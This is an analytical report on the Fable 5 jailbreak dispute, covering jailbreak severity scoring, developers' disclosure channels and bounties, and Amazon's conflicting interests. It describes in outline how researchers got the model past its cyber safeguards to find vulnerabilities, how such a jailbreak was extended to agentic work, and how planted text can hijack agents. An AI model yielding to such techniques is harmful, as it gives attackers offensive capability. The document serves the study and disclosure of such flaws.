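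If the person using Fable 5 did clearly better, the technique exposed dangerous capability. Anthropic says that it "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but all the comparisons it describes use Amazon's examples. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test on harder code.

CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, was better placed than most to run such a test. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it had little reason to flatter Anthropic. Its reported praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the decision to force the model offline. But Anthropic relayed that praise without any method or results, and general praise does not establish how serious one technique was. Resilient Cyber overstates CAISI's role by writing that it independently verified the new classifier's success rate, which Anthropic itself does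 not claim.

### Who had read the report, and what they stood to gain

Everyone known to have judged the report from the inside had some reason to prefer one answer.

| Reader | How they got the report | Judgement | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers wrote it | The technique bypassed the safeguards and produced information an attacker could use | Its credibility as a finder, and its investment in Anthropic |
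| Anthropic | It had reviewed a copy by 12 June | Minor | Its newest models were offline |
| US officials | Amazon shared it on 11 June | Serious enough to withdraw the model | They had to justify an unprecedented order |
| Katie Moussouris | Anthropic gave it to her privately | Not a real bypass | No payment from Anthropic, but a long record of opposing broad export controls on security work |

Moussouris is unusually well qualified to comment on export controls, but her experience may also bias her. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served on the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions for defensive work, so she was likely to see the Fable order as a repeat of the same mistake.

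Moussouris's description of the experiment deserves more trust than her verdict on it. Amazon and the government both had the report and could have corrected her, but Mowshowitz, writing two days after Anthropic's staff went to Washington, had seen nobody say she was lying or mistaken. This is only modest support, because officials often keep quiet about security matters. The open letter against the controls adds less. Moussouris says her colleagues in the industry had not yet read the paper, so they could speak about the harm to defenders but not about what Amazon had found.

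### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic's description of the finding as minor depends on its safety margin, the requests its classifiers block as a precaution although they are probably harmless. Anthropic's July guide sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic blocks these until it has better ways to limit them to people it can trust. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, are more useful for defence than for attack. Anthropic expects to allow many of them but still blocks a large fraction, and these blocked requests make up most of the safety margin. The classifiers should not block benign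 uses, such as debugging and patching.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two of these categories. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but counts searching for easier flaws as low-risk. A request to examine a file looks the same whichever kind of flaw the file contains, so the classifiers have to block many harmless searches to catch the few that would find the harder flaws.

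This partly explains how Amazon and Anthropic could disagree in good faith about the same exchange. Users get the same refusal whether a request is dangerous or only falls inside the margin. Amazon's researchers saw the model refuse and then comply, which most people would call a broken safeguard. Anthropic knew it had set refusals to begin well before requests became dangerous. It published its detailed list of categories only after the dispute, so in June anyone who found a failure had less to compare the model's behaviour against.

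Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the other cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That claim matters because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded independently, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The 99% figure covers only "the specific technique" that Amazon described, so it does not show how well the classifier handles variants.

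The effect on harmless coding requests is harder to measure, because Anthropic doesn't say how many the new classifier flags or how much that number has risen. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She was wrong about the reported technique, at least by Anthropic's numbers, but apparently right about the side effect. Resilient Cyber's author triggered the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and the system switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

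Fable 5 now handles every blocked request with that switch. This makes blocking less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the new classifier therefore protects the public from very little, though sending requests to a weaker model is a real protection if the technique could have reached Mythos-level abilities.

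Anthropic has since relaxed this part of its safeguards. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, says that the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, although Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, match or exceed Mythos 5 in its cybersecurity tests. Fable 5, a weaker model, refused this kind of work when Amazon's researchers asked for it directly. Anthropic may have decided that such work was never dangerous, or that enough other tools could do it by then.

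### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When the controls ended, nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June and published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a few days later. The scale covers only cybersecurity. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other public models. The top score is 4, for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that mixes good results with many false ones scores lower, because the attacker must supply the expertise to tell them apart.
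- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. The relevant skill is in handling language models, not in hacking.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is public, or so obvious that it might as well be, gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

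The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 ("informational"), however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output that is alarming in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon; and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. Moussouris's claim that the Fable behaviour could not be fixed was part of her case for leaving the model alone. In an assessment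 of a jailbreak that did add capability, the same claim would be a reason to raise the level.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Help with SQL injection, a common attack on databases, rates CJS-0 if it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

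The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on what other tools can already do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have rated as severe, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would add no capability, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

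This makes sense as a measure of what an attacker gains, but the baseline includes other companies' models, so a developer that releases a capable model with weak safeguards lowers the severity score of everyone else's jailbreaks. If ten models each leaked the same dangerous ability, all ten could score zero because an attacker could have used one of the other nine.

### How CNAS and the software industry score severity

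CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. They overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the output, given what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does the technique work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it survive long conversations and independent work by the model? | No separate axis | Depth |
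| How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How many people can obtain or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's measure of universality covers more than hacking, so a prompt that also draws out help with chemical weapons would rate higher. Its measure of depth runs from a single exchange through longer conversations to tasks that a model carries out on its own over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute first jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges and then extended the technique to multi-step agentic work, which made the jailbreak more serious by this measure. Anthropic's scale captures some of this depth under ease of weaponisation, since the attacker has less to do when the model does more of the work. CNAS does not assign points or have a rule that ends the assessment early. It would have CAISI and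 the National Security Agency make the judgement, whereas Anthropic's draft does not name an assessor.

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a model. CVSS gives software makers, security teams and regulators a common language, but Resilient Cyber warns that organisations have relied on it too heavily. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is attacking it or whether the vulnerable machine is reachable from the internet. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a decision procedure that considers more of this context.

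Jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way. A technique that works on a shop's customer service chatbot may also work on an agent that controls a company's live systems. The second case is far more dangerous, but none of Anthropic's axes measures what the jailbroken model can access. The axes also do not record whether criminals are already using the technique, although Anthropic says it would respond immediately to a technique that was helping to cripple a power grid or a banking system.

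### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

No official score for Amazon's finding is public, but readers can apply Anthropic's draft to each side's version of the facts. The government column below assumes the technique did what Sacks and Fox Business' sources said it did.

| Axis | Anthropic's facts | The government's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models did the same tasks | Up to 4: the technique unlocked Mythos's cyber abilities |
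| Breadth | Not scored | High: it worked on offensive tasks in general |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Uncertain: simple wording, but several steps by hand |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: Amazon found it within days of the release |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The two sides disagree mostly about capability gain. They would probably give similar scores for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, because neither disputes how the researchers worded their requests or how quickly they found the technique. Discoverability rose once Moussouris had published the key prompts. The sides would differ on breadth, but even by Anthropic's account the technique found several vulnerabilities, so the breadth score would be above zero.

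The rule about zero makes the disagreement larger. Suppose the other three axes came to five points. A capability gain of 4 would give a total of nine and a gain of 1 would give six, but a gain of zero would make the total zero. An assessor's most important decision is therefore whether the gain is zero or just small, which is also the hardest decision to make from a handful of examples. If Fable 5 had found one flaw that the weaker models missed, the finding could have moved from "informational" to the middle of the scale.

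An assessor also has to decide whether to score what a jailbreak has produced or what it could produce. Anthropic's examples mostly score what it has produced, and on that basis CJS-0 looks right for Amazon's report. Officials, however, were worried about what an attacker might get next. Assessors could account for that worry, because the draft lets them raise a score when the rubric understates the danger, but it does not specify how much evidence they would need. Mowshowitz's experiment would provide the right kind of evidence.

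### Can the developer and the finder write the scale?

Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as a software maker's scores for its own flaws. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic's main defence on 12 June was that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. Less than a month later, it published a scale under which the failure would automatically score zero if that defence is true.

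This objection has some good replies. CNAS neither made the model nor found the jailbreak, and it put "already-available capabilities" at the bottom of its own scale before Anthropic's came out, so the idea is not special pleading. The rule that a level can rise but not fall makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding. Amazon and Anthropic had partly opposed interests, since a score of zero would have cleared Anthropic and made Amazon's warning look like a false alarm. Anthropic also calls the scale an early draft, asks for criticism from academics, civil society and government, and wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

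These replies defend the design better than the scoring. A developer that does its own assessment can still set capability gain to zero, and the floor then protects nobody. To check that judgement, an assessor would need the finder's report, several rival models for comparison, and preferably the model without its safeguards, to see what the jailbreak might have released. Few organisations outside the developer have all of these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers contest the severity of even FAR.AI's findings.

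Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to a standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. Moving the work there would bring in more authors but keep the interested parties involved, because the scoring project's founding members include people from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google, as well as NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member.

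By November the work had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum has proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum in 2023, and Amazon joined in 2024.

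## Where can an uninvited finder report, and on what terms?

Someone who finds a jailbreak but has no contract, partnership or friend at the company has to use whatever channel the developer offers to strangers. Those channels vary with the developer and with what the jailbreak helps people do. Anthropic accepts cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone, on fairly open terms. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks that yield help with biological weapons, but only to accepted applicants who have signed an NDA. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

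Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test such a process by widening the invitation-only bounty it ran with HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes.

### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its cybersecurity programme on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted the export controls on Fable 5. Under the programme's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, anyone may submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to any other developer it affects. Anthropic reviews submissions itself and pays nothing for them.

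Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock, and that it would notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. A stranger's report can therefore reach US officials, but only after Anthropic judges the jailbreak significant.

The terms for biology are much stricter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing scheme that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers running. They look for one technique that draws detailed answers across the set. Anthropic scores the answers against an internal rubric and decides the payment at its sole discretion.

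Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish whatever participants submit.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this programme as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's page mentions only biological threats. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent would apparently fall outside the programme.

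They also write that a researcher who isn't accepted, or who won't sign, has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. That is too strong in Anthropic's case. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for anyone to report a universal jailbreak involving biological threats. The page mentioned no reward and no deadline for a reply. Anthropic's public security bounty policy, updated in May 2026, puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

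An uninvited finder can send a report to Anthropic, but what happens next is less clear. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security bounty within three business days, but it is unclear whether that promise also covers reports sent to its email address for jailbreaks.

### OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. The programme started with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI intends to continue it with later models.

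In the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, participants had to find a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. An NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, but it too excludes jailbreaks. It accepts, for example, attacks in which text planted by an outsider hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may make an exception for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. Many serious jailbreaks would probably fail that test, because the person harmed is often not a user and the fix is often partial.

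Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI now pays up to nearly $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw, more than three times its reward for a universal biological jailbreak.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's bounty for AI products covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google directs people who want to report harmful content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels built into Google's product. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but users receive no acknowledgement. Another is a legal form with a question about why the content is unlawful in the user's country and a warning that Google may take no action.

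Neither has a place to describe the method, so Google would receive one bad answer but not the technique that produced it, which its engineers would need to block similar answers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave put Meta in the same group. SpaceXAI also excludes "model issues" from its bounty, but it gives an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

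One unanswered email is weak evidence of how SpaceXAI treats reports in general, and its engineers may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether they did. A responsible finder also can't publish a working method for getting chemical weapon instructions once a deadline passes, as they could with a software flaw, so the developer risks less by ignoring the report.

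The table lists the terms for reporting jailbreaks. Its entries for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme and for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are based on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August account.

| Channel | Who may submit | NDA | May the finder tell others? | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Anyone | No | Other affected developers, yes; the public, once the timing is agreed | Anthropic |
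| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent | Anthropic, with an internal rubric |
| Anthropic, public biology form | Anyone | None mentioned | Not stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | The NDA covers all findings | OpenAI |
| Google, in-product feedback | Any user | No | Not stated | Google |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Anyone | No | Not stated | SpaceXAI |
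| Meta | Jailbreaks out of scope | – | – | – |

None of the published terms for the two biology bounties makes an exception for telling a government.

Outside ratings are a poor guide to these differences. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. That category covers much more than disclosure, which may be why Google got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI even though it excludes jailbreaks and they pay for reports of them.

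### One report, many recipients

Before designing their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems to learn how these channels fit together. Four belonged to developers (one each to Anthropic and Google, two to OpenAI), and the rest to security coordinators such as CERT/CC and to organisations that collect reports of AI failures. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people from AI developers and 14 academics. Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had already found.

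Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know that Anthropic and OpenAI had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 reporting systems let a finder stay anonymous. Anthropic's was one of them, but the company has since closed its older form and moved reports to its public bounty, where testers must use an address tied to a HackerOne account.

Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, and eight, including systems at all three developers, provide for coordination with other organisations. Yet the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A developer's stated willingness to coordinate is therefore weak evidence that it does so.

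The forms vary widely. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, but of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgent it is, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

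FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, replaces the separate forms with one:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and goes no further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
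2. The finder describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can fill up to 30. The earlier answers determine which questions appear.
3. The tool writes the report in a standard format that other computer systems can read. From the model named in the report, it works out a list of likely recipients: developers, security teams, coordinators and incident databases.
4. The finder chooses among them, and the tool sends each one a copy through an automated link or an official email address. Finders who would rather handle this themselves can download the report, and the tool stores nothing centrally.

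This removes a lot of tedious work, and it helps most with jailbreaks that affect several companies. It also sends the report to CERT/CC, which has experience pressing reluctant companies to respond. But no recipient has to act on a report. If a developer offers only an email address, a FLARE-AI report will presumably go to the same inbox as any other.

Choosing more recipients in the last step makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner.

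### The argument over NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly that the biology bounties' NDAs have no end date, so a participant may have to stay silent forever, even after a fix. A software embargo, by comparison, lasts a few months and still lets the finder warn other affected companies in private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unclear whether someone who signs one developer's NDA may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model.

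They argue that this leaves skilled people with two bad choices: keeping their findings secret or posting them on X, as many do. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants whose submissions OpenAI rejected would have no recourse and would still have to stay silent. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

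The case for secrecy is serious, though, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it. They agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix would help people who want to cause mass harm, and they cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help design explosives and plan attacks.

Developers could also argue for keeping "resolved" jailbreaks confidential, because fixes are often partial and an old jailbreak can give an attacker a useful starting point. Anthropic's draft severity scale also gives a jailbreak a lower score if it stays confidential. The test questions need protection too, because their wording could show an attacker what to ask for.

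Biology may also deserve stricter terms than cybersecurity. Publishing a software flaw lets defenders repair their own systems, but hardly anyone can protect themselves by reading how someone got a model to explain a pathogen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. Both explanations could be true. Pressure could explain when Anthropic opened up, and the nature of the risk could explain why it did so only in cybersecurity.

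These arguments justify keeping prompts, answers and test questions secret for a long time, perhaps permanently. They are much weaker reasons for hiding that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the developer took to fix it. An attacker gains little from knowing that someone broke a model's biology safeguards in March and that the developer fixed the problem in May, but customers, governments and rival developers with the same weakness would learn a good deal from it.

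Developers also have mixed motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack, which gives them a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. They also suggest that developers may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that these motives explain any particular silence, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same result.

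A finder cannot get both money and the right to publish from Anthropic's jailbreak programmes, because the open programme pays nothing and the paid one requires confidentiality. Yet Anthropic has itself argued, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, that a lack of legitimate and well-paid channels is dangerous because a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Safe harbour

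Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use, so a finder who reports one is also admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith testers for such violations. In March 2024, several hundred researchers and other signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. In 2025, Longpre and other academics asked for disclosure programmes covering all kinds of AI flaw, with legal protection for finders, and for a shared system to pass reports on.

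Researchers have since built much of that shared system themselves, as FLARE-AI. Legal protection for jailbreaks has been slower to arrive. In the safe harbour clause of its security bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy's rules. But the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this leaves it unclear whether the promise covers them. The clause also doesn't mention account suspensions, and Anthropic reserves the sole right to decide whether someone acted in good faith.

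The rule that researchers must not exploit a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove it exists fits jailbreaks particularly badly. It suits a hole in a database, where retrieving one harmless record is proof enough. But Anthropic's biology bounty pays according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. A finder outside the bounty who stops at the first worrying sentence may have too little to show that the jailbreak is serious, but may lose the safe harbour by continuing.

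Longpre and colleagues still call safe harbour protection "essential" in their 2026 paper, and add that a better reporting tool does not settle whether a researcher is liable.

### How developers share findings with one another

A large developer might share a report more widely than the finder is allowed to. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models. The forum had six members by mid-2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

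The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what members may exchange: information about ways past a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, they can use a rival's jailbreak to strengthen their own classifiers or design a test, but not in a sales pitch.

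The arrangement seems to work to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their safeguards. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much members share. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel.

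Competition law is one reason for members to be cautious, since they are rivals exchanging confidential information about their products. In testimony to a US House subcommittee, the Forum's executive director asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum also wants voluntary sharing kept separate from compulsory incident reporting, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty. That reasoning is probably right, but the separation also keeps most of what they learn out of public view.

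An independent finder cannot submit to this channel directly. An outsider's jailbreak report reaches it only if a member decides to pass it on. SpaceXAI was not among the members that could receive such a report. The Forum planned to bring in other developers and to explore sharing with governments.

There is no published account of whether Amazon used this channel for the Fable 5 jailbreak. Amazon would not have needed it, because it could speak to Anthropic directly. The Forum's published limits apply to what members do with information they receive, so they would not have stopped Amazon from taking its own finding to officials.

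### Who gets an answer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the official routes often failed to reach the right team, so they had to approach people they knew at the companies. Most researchers have no such contacts. Amazon had far better contacts, and its chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak in the week Fable 5 came out.

A researcher who followed the rules of Anthropic's security bounty could not have done that. The rules forbid telling any third party that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and they make no exception for governments. Nobody has suggested that Amazon was reporting under those rules.

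The difference matters most when the developer disagrees with the finder. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that an independent researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well have been right. It also judged Amazon's finding to be minor, but by then Amazon had given its report to the US government, which disagreed and had the power to act.

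## What do cloud partners and investors stand to gain or lose from what they find?

Amazon is Anthropic's shareholder, lender, chip supplier, reseller and customer. It also sells AI models that compete with Claude, has invested in OpenAI and works for the US government. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

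A cloud partner or investor that finds a safeguard failure can say nothing, press the developer to fix it quietly, exaggerate it, or report it to the government early to protect itself. Amazon's ties to Anthropic give it some reason to do each.

### What Amazon owns

Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, loans the lender can exchange for shares. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent another $10 billion on non-voting preferred stock, according to *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* (董, 2026).

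These holdings rose in value so fast that any figure needs a date. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reproduces the values in Amazon's filing for the end of March. Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) estimated the stake in early June, a week before the dispute over Fable 5. The November figures use the share count in Anthropic's final prospectus and the first-day closing price reported in Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

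| Date | Holding | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Notes ($42.2 billion) and non-voting preferred stock ($32.0 billion) | $74.2 billion |
| 4 June 2026 | The same kinds of holding, at Anthropic's new $965 billion valuation | $135–160 billion |
| 19 November 2026, at the $83 offer price | 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of Anthropic | $161 billion |
| The same day, if Amazon had converted all its notes | 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% | $289 billion |
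| The same day, at the closing price of just over $97 | 1.94 billion shares | $188 billion |

Amazon's shares in Anthropic give it no vote. They are Class N stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a non-voting class held mainly by strategic business partners. A company that Anthropic's co-founders organised has 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. If Amazon sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting shares for the buyer.

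When Amazon completed its first $4 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2024, it said it would have no seat on the company's board. So it cannot use its shares to make Anthropic fix a jailbreak. It has to persuade Anthropic, use its leverage as a supplier and reseller, or go to someone else.

Amazon's interests as a lender to Anthropic are nearly the same as its interests as a shareholder, because its notes convert into shares at low prices. A lender would usually be more cautious than a shareholder because it cares most about getting its money back, but repayment accounts for little of what Amazon's notes are worth. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. At the offer price, a dollar lent at the lower conversion price would buy shares worth about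 $40. At the end of June, Amazon valued notes with $6.2 billion of principal at $97.9 billion, and repayment alone would have been worth about 6% of that.

### Amazon's other roles

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, "regardless of actual usage". A 19-day shutdown does not reduce the bill, so as a supplier Amazon would worry only about damage that lasted long enough to leave Anthropic unable to pay. Amazon also has a second large customer for its Trainium AI chips, OpenAI. It announced up to five gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic and about two for OpenAI, starting in 2027.

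Amazon resells Claude, so it loses income as soon as a model goes offline. Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The share was 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

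The fees are still small compared with the stake. Lichtenberg relays a Bloomberg report that payments to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they came to at least $15 million a day. At that rate, fees for 19 days would total about $280 million across all the partners and every Claude model. Only two models were offline, and some of their users probably switched to other models on the same cloud.

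Amazon is also a customer. It uses Claude in products such as its Alexa+ assistant, and through Project Glasswing it uses Mythos to find vulnerabilities in its own software. It would normally want a safeguard flaw fixed without losing access to the model.

Amazon could also benefit if customers lost confidence in Claude, because they might move to Amazon's own Nova models or to OpenAI. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion.

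Amazon also has government customers, including the US Air Force, which it listed among its new cloud agreements in early 2026. In its statement to GeekWire about the June calls, Amazon said governments consult it because it serves many public and private customers. Officials would have good reason to be angry if they learned that such a supplier had known of a dangerous jailbreak and kept quiet.

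| Amazon's role | What a damaging finding could do | What Amazon has most reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder and lender | Lower Anthropic's value, or prevent a more costly failure later | Stay silent if the flaw seems trivial, seek a quiet fix if it seems serious |
| Chip and computing supplier | Little, unless Anthropic can no longer pay | Seek a quiet fix |
| Reseller | Stop sales, or lead to complaints if an attacker uses the flaw | Seek a quiet fix, and tell others if the fix is slow |
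| Customer | Take away a useful tool | Seek a quiet fix |
| Maker of rival models and investor in OpenAI | Send Claude's customers elsewhere | Exaggerate |
| Government contractor | Raise the question of what Amazon knew and when | Tell the government early |

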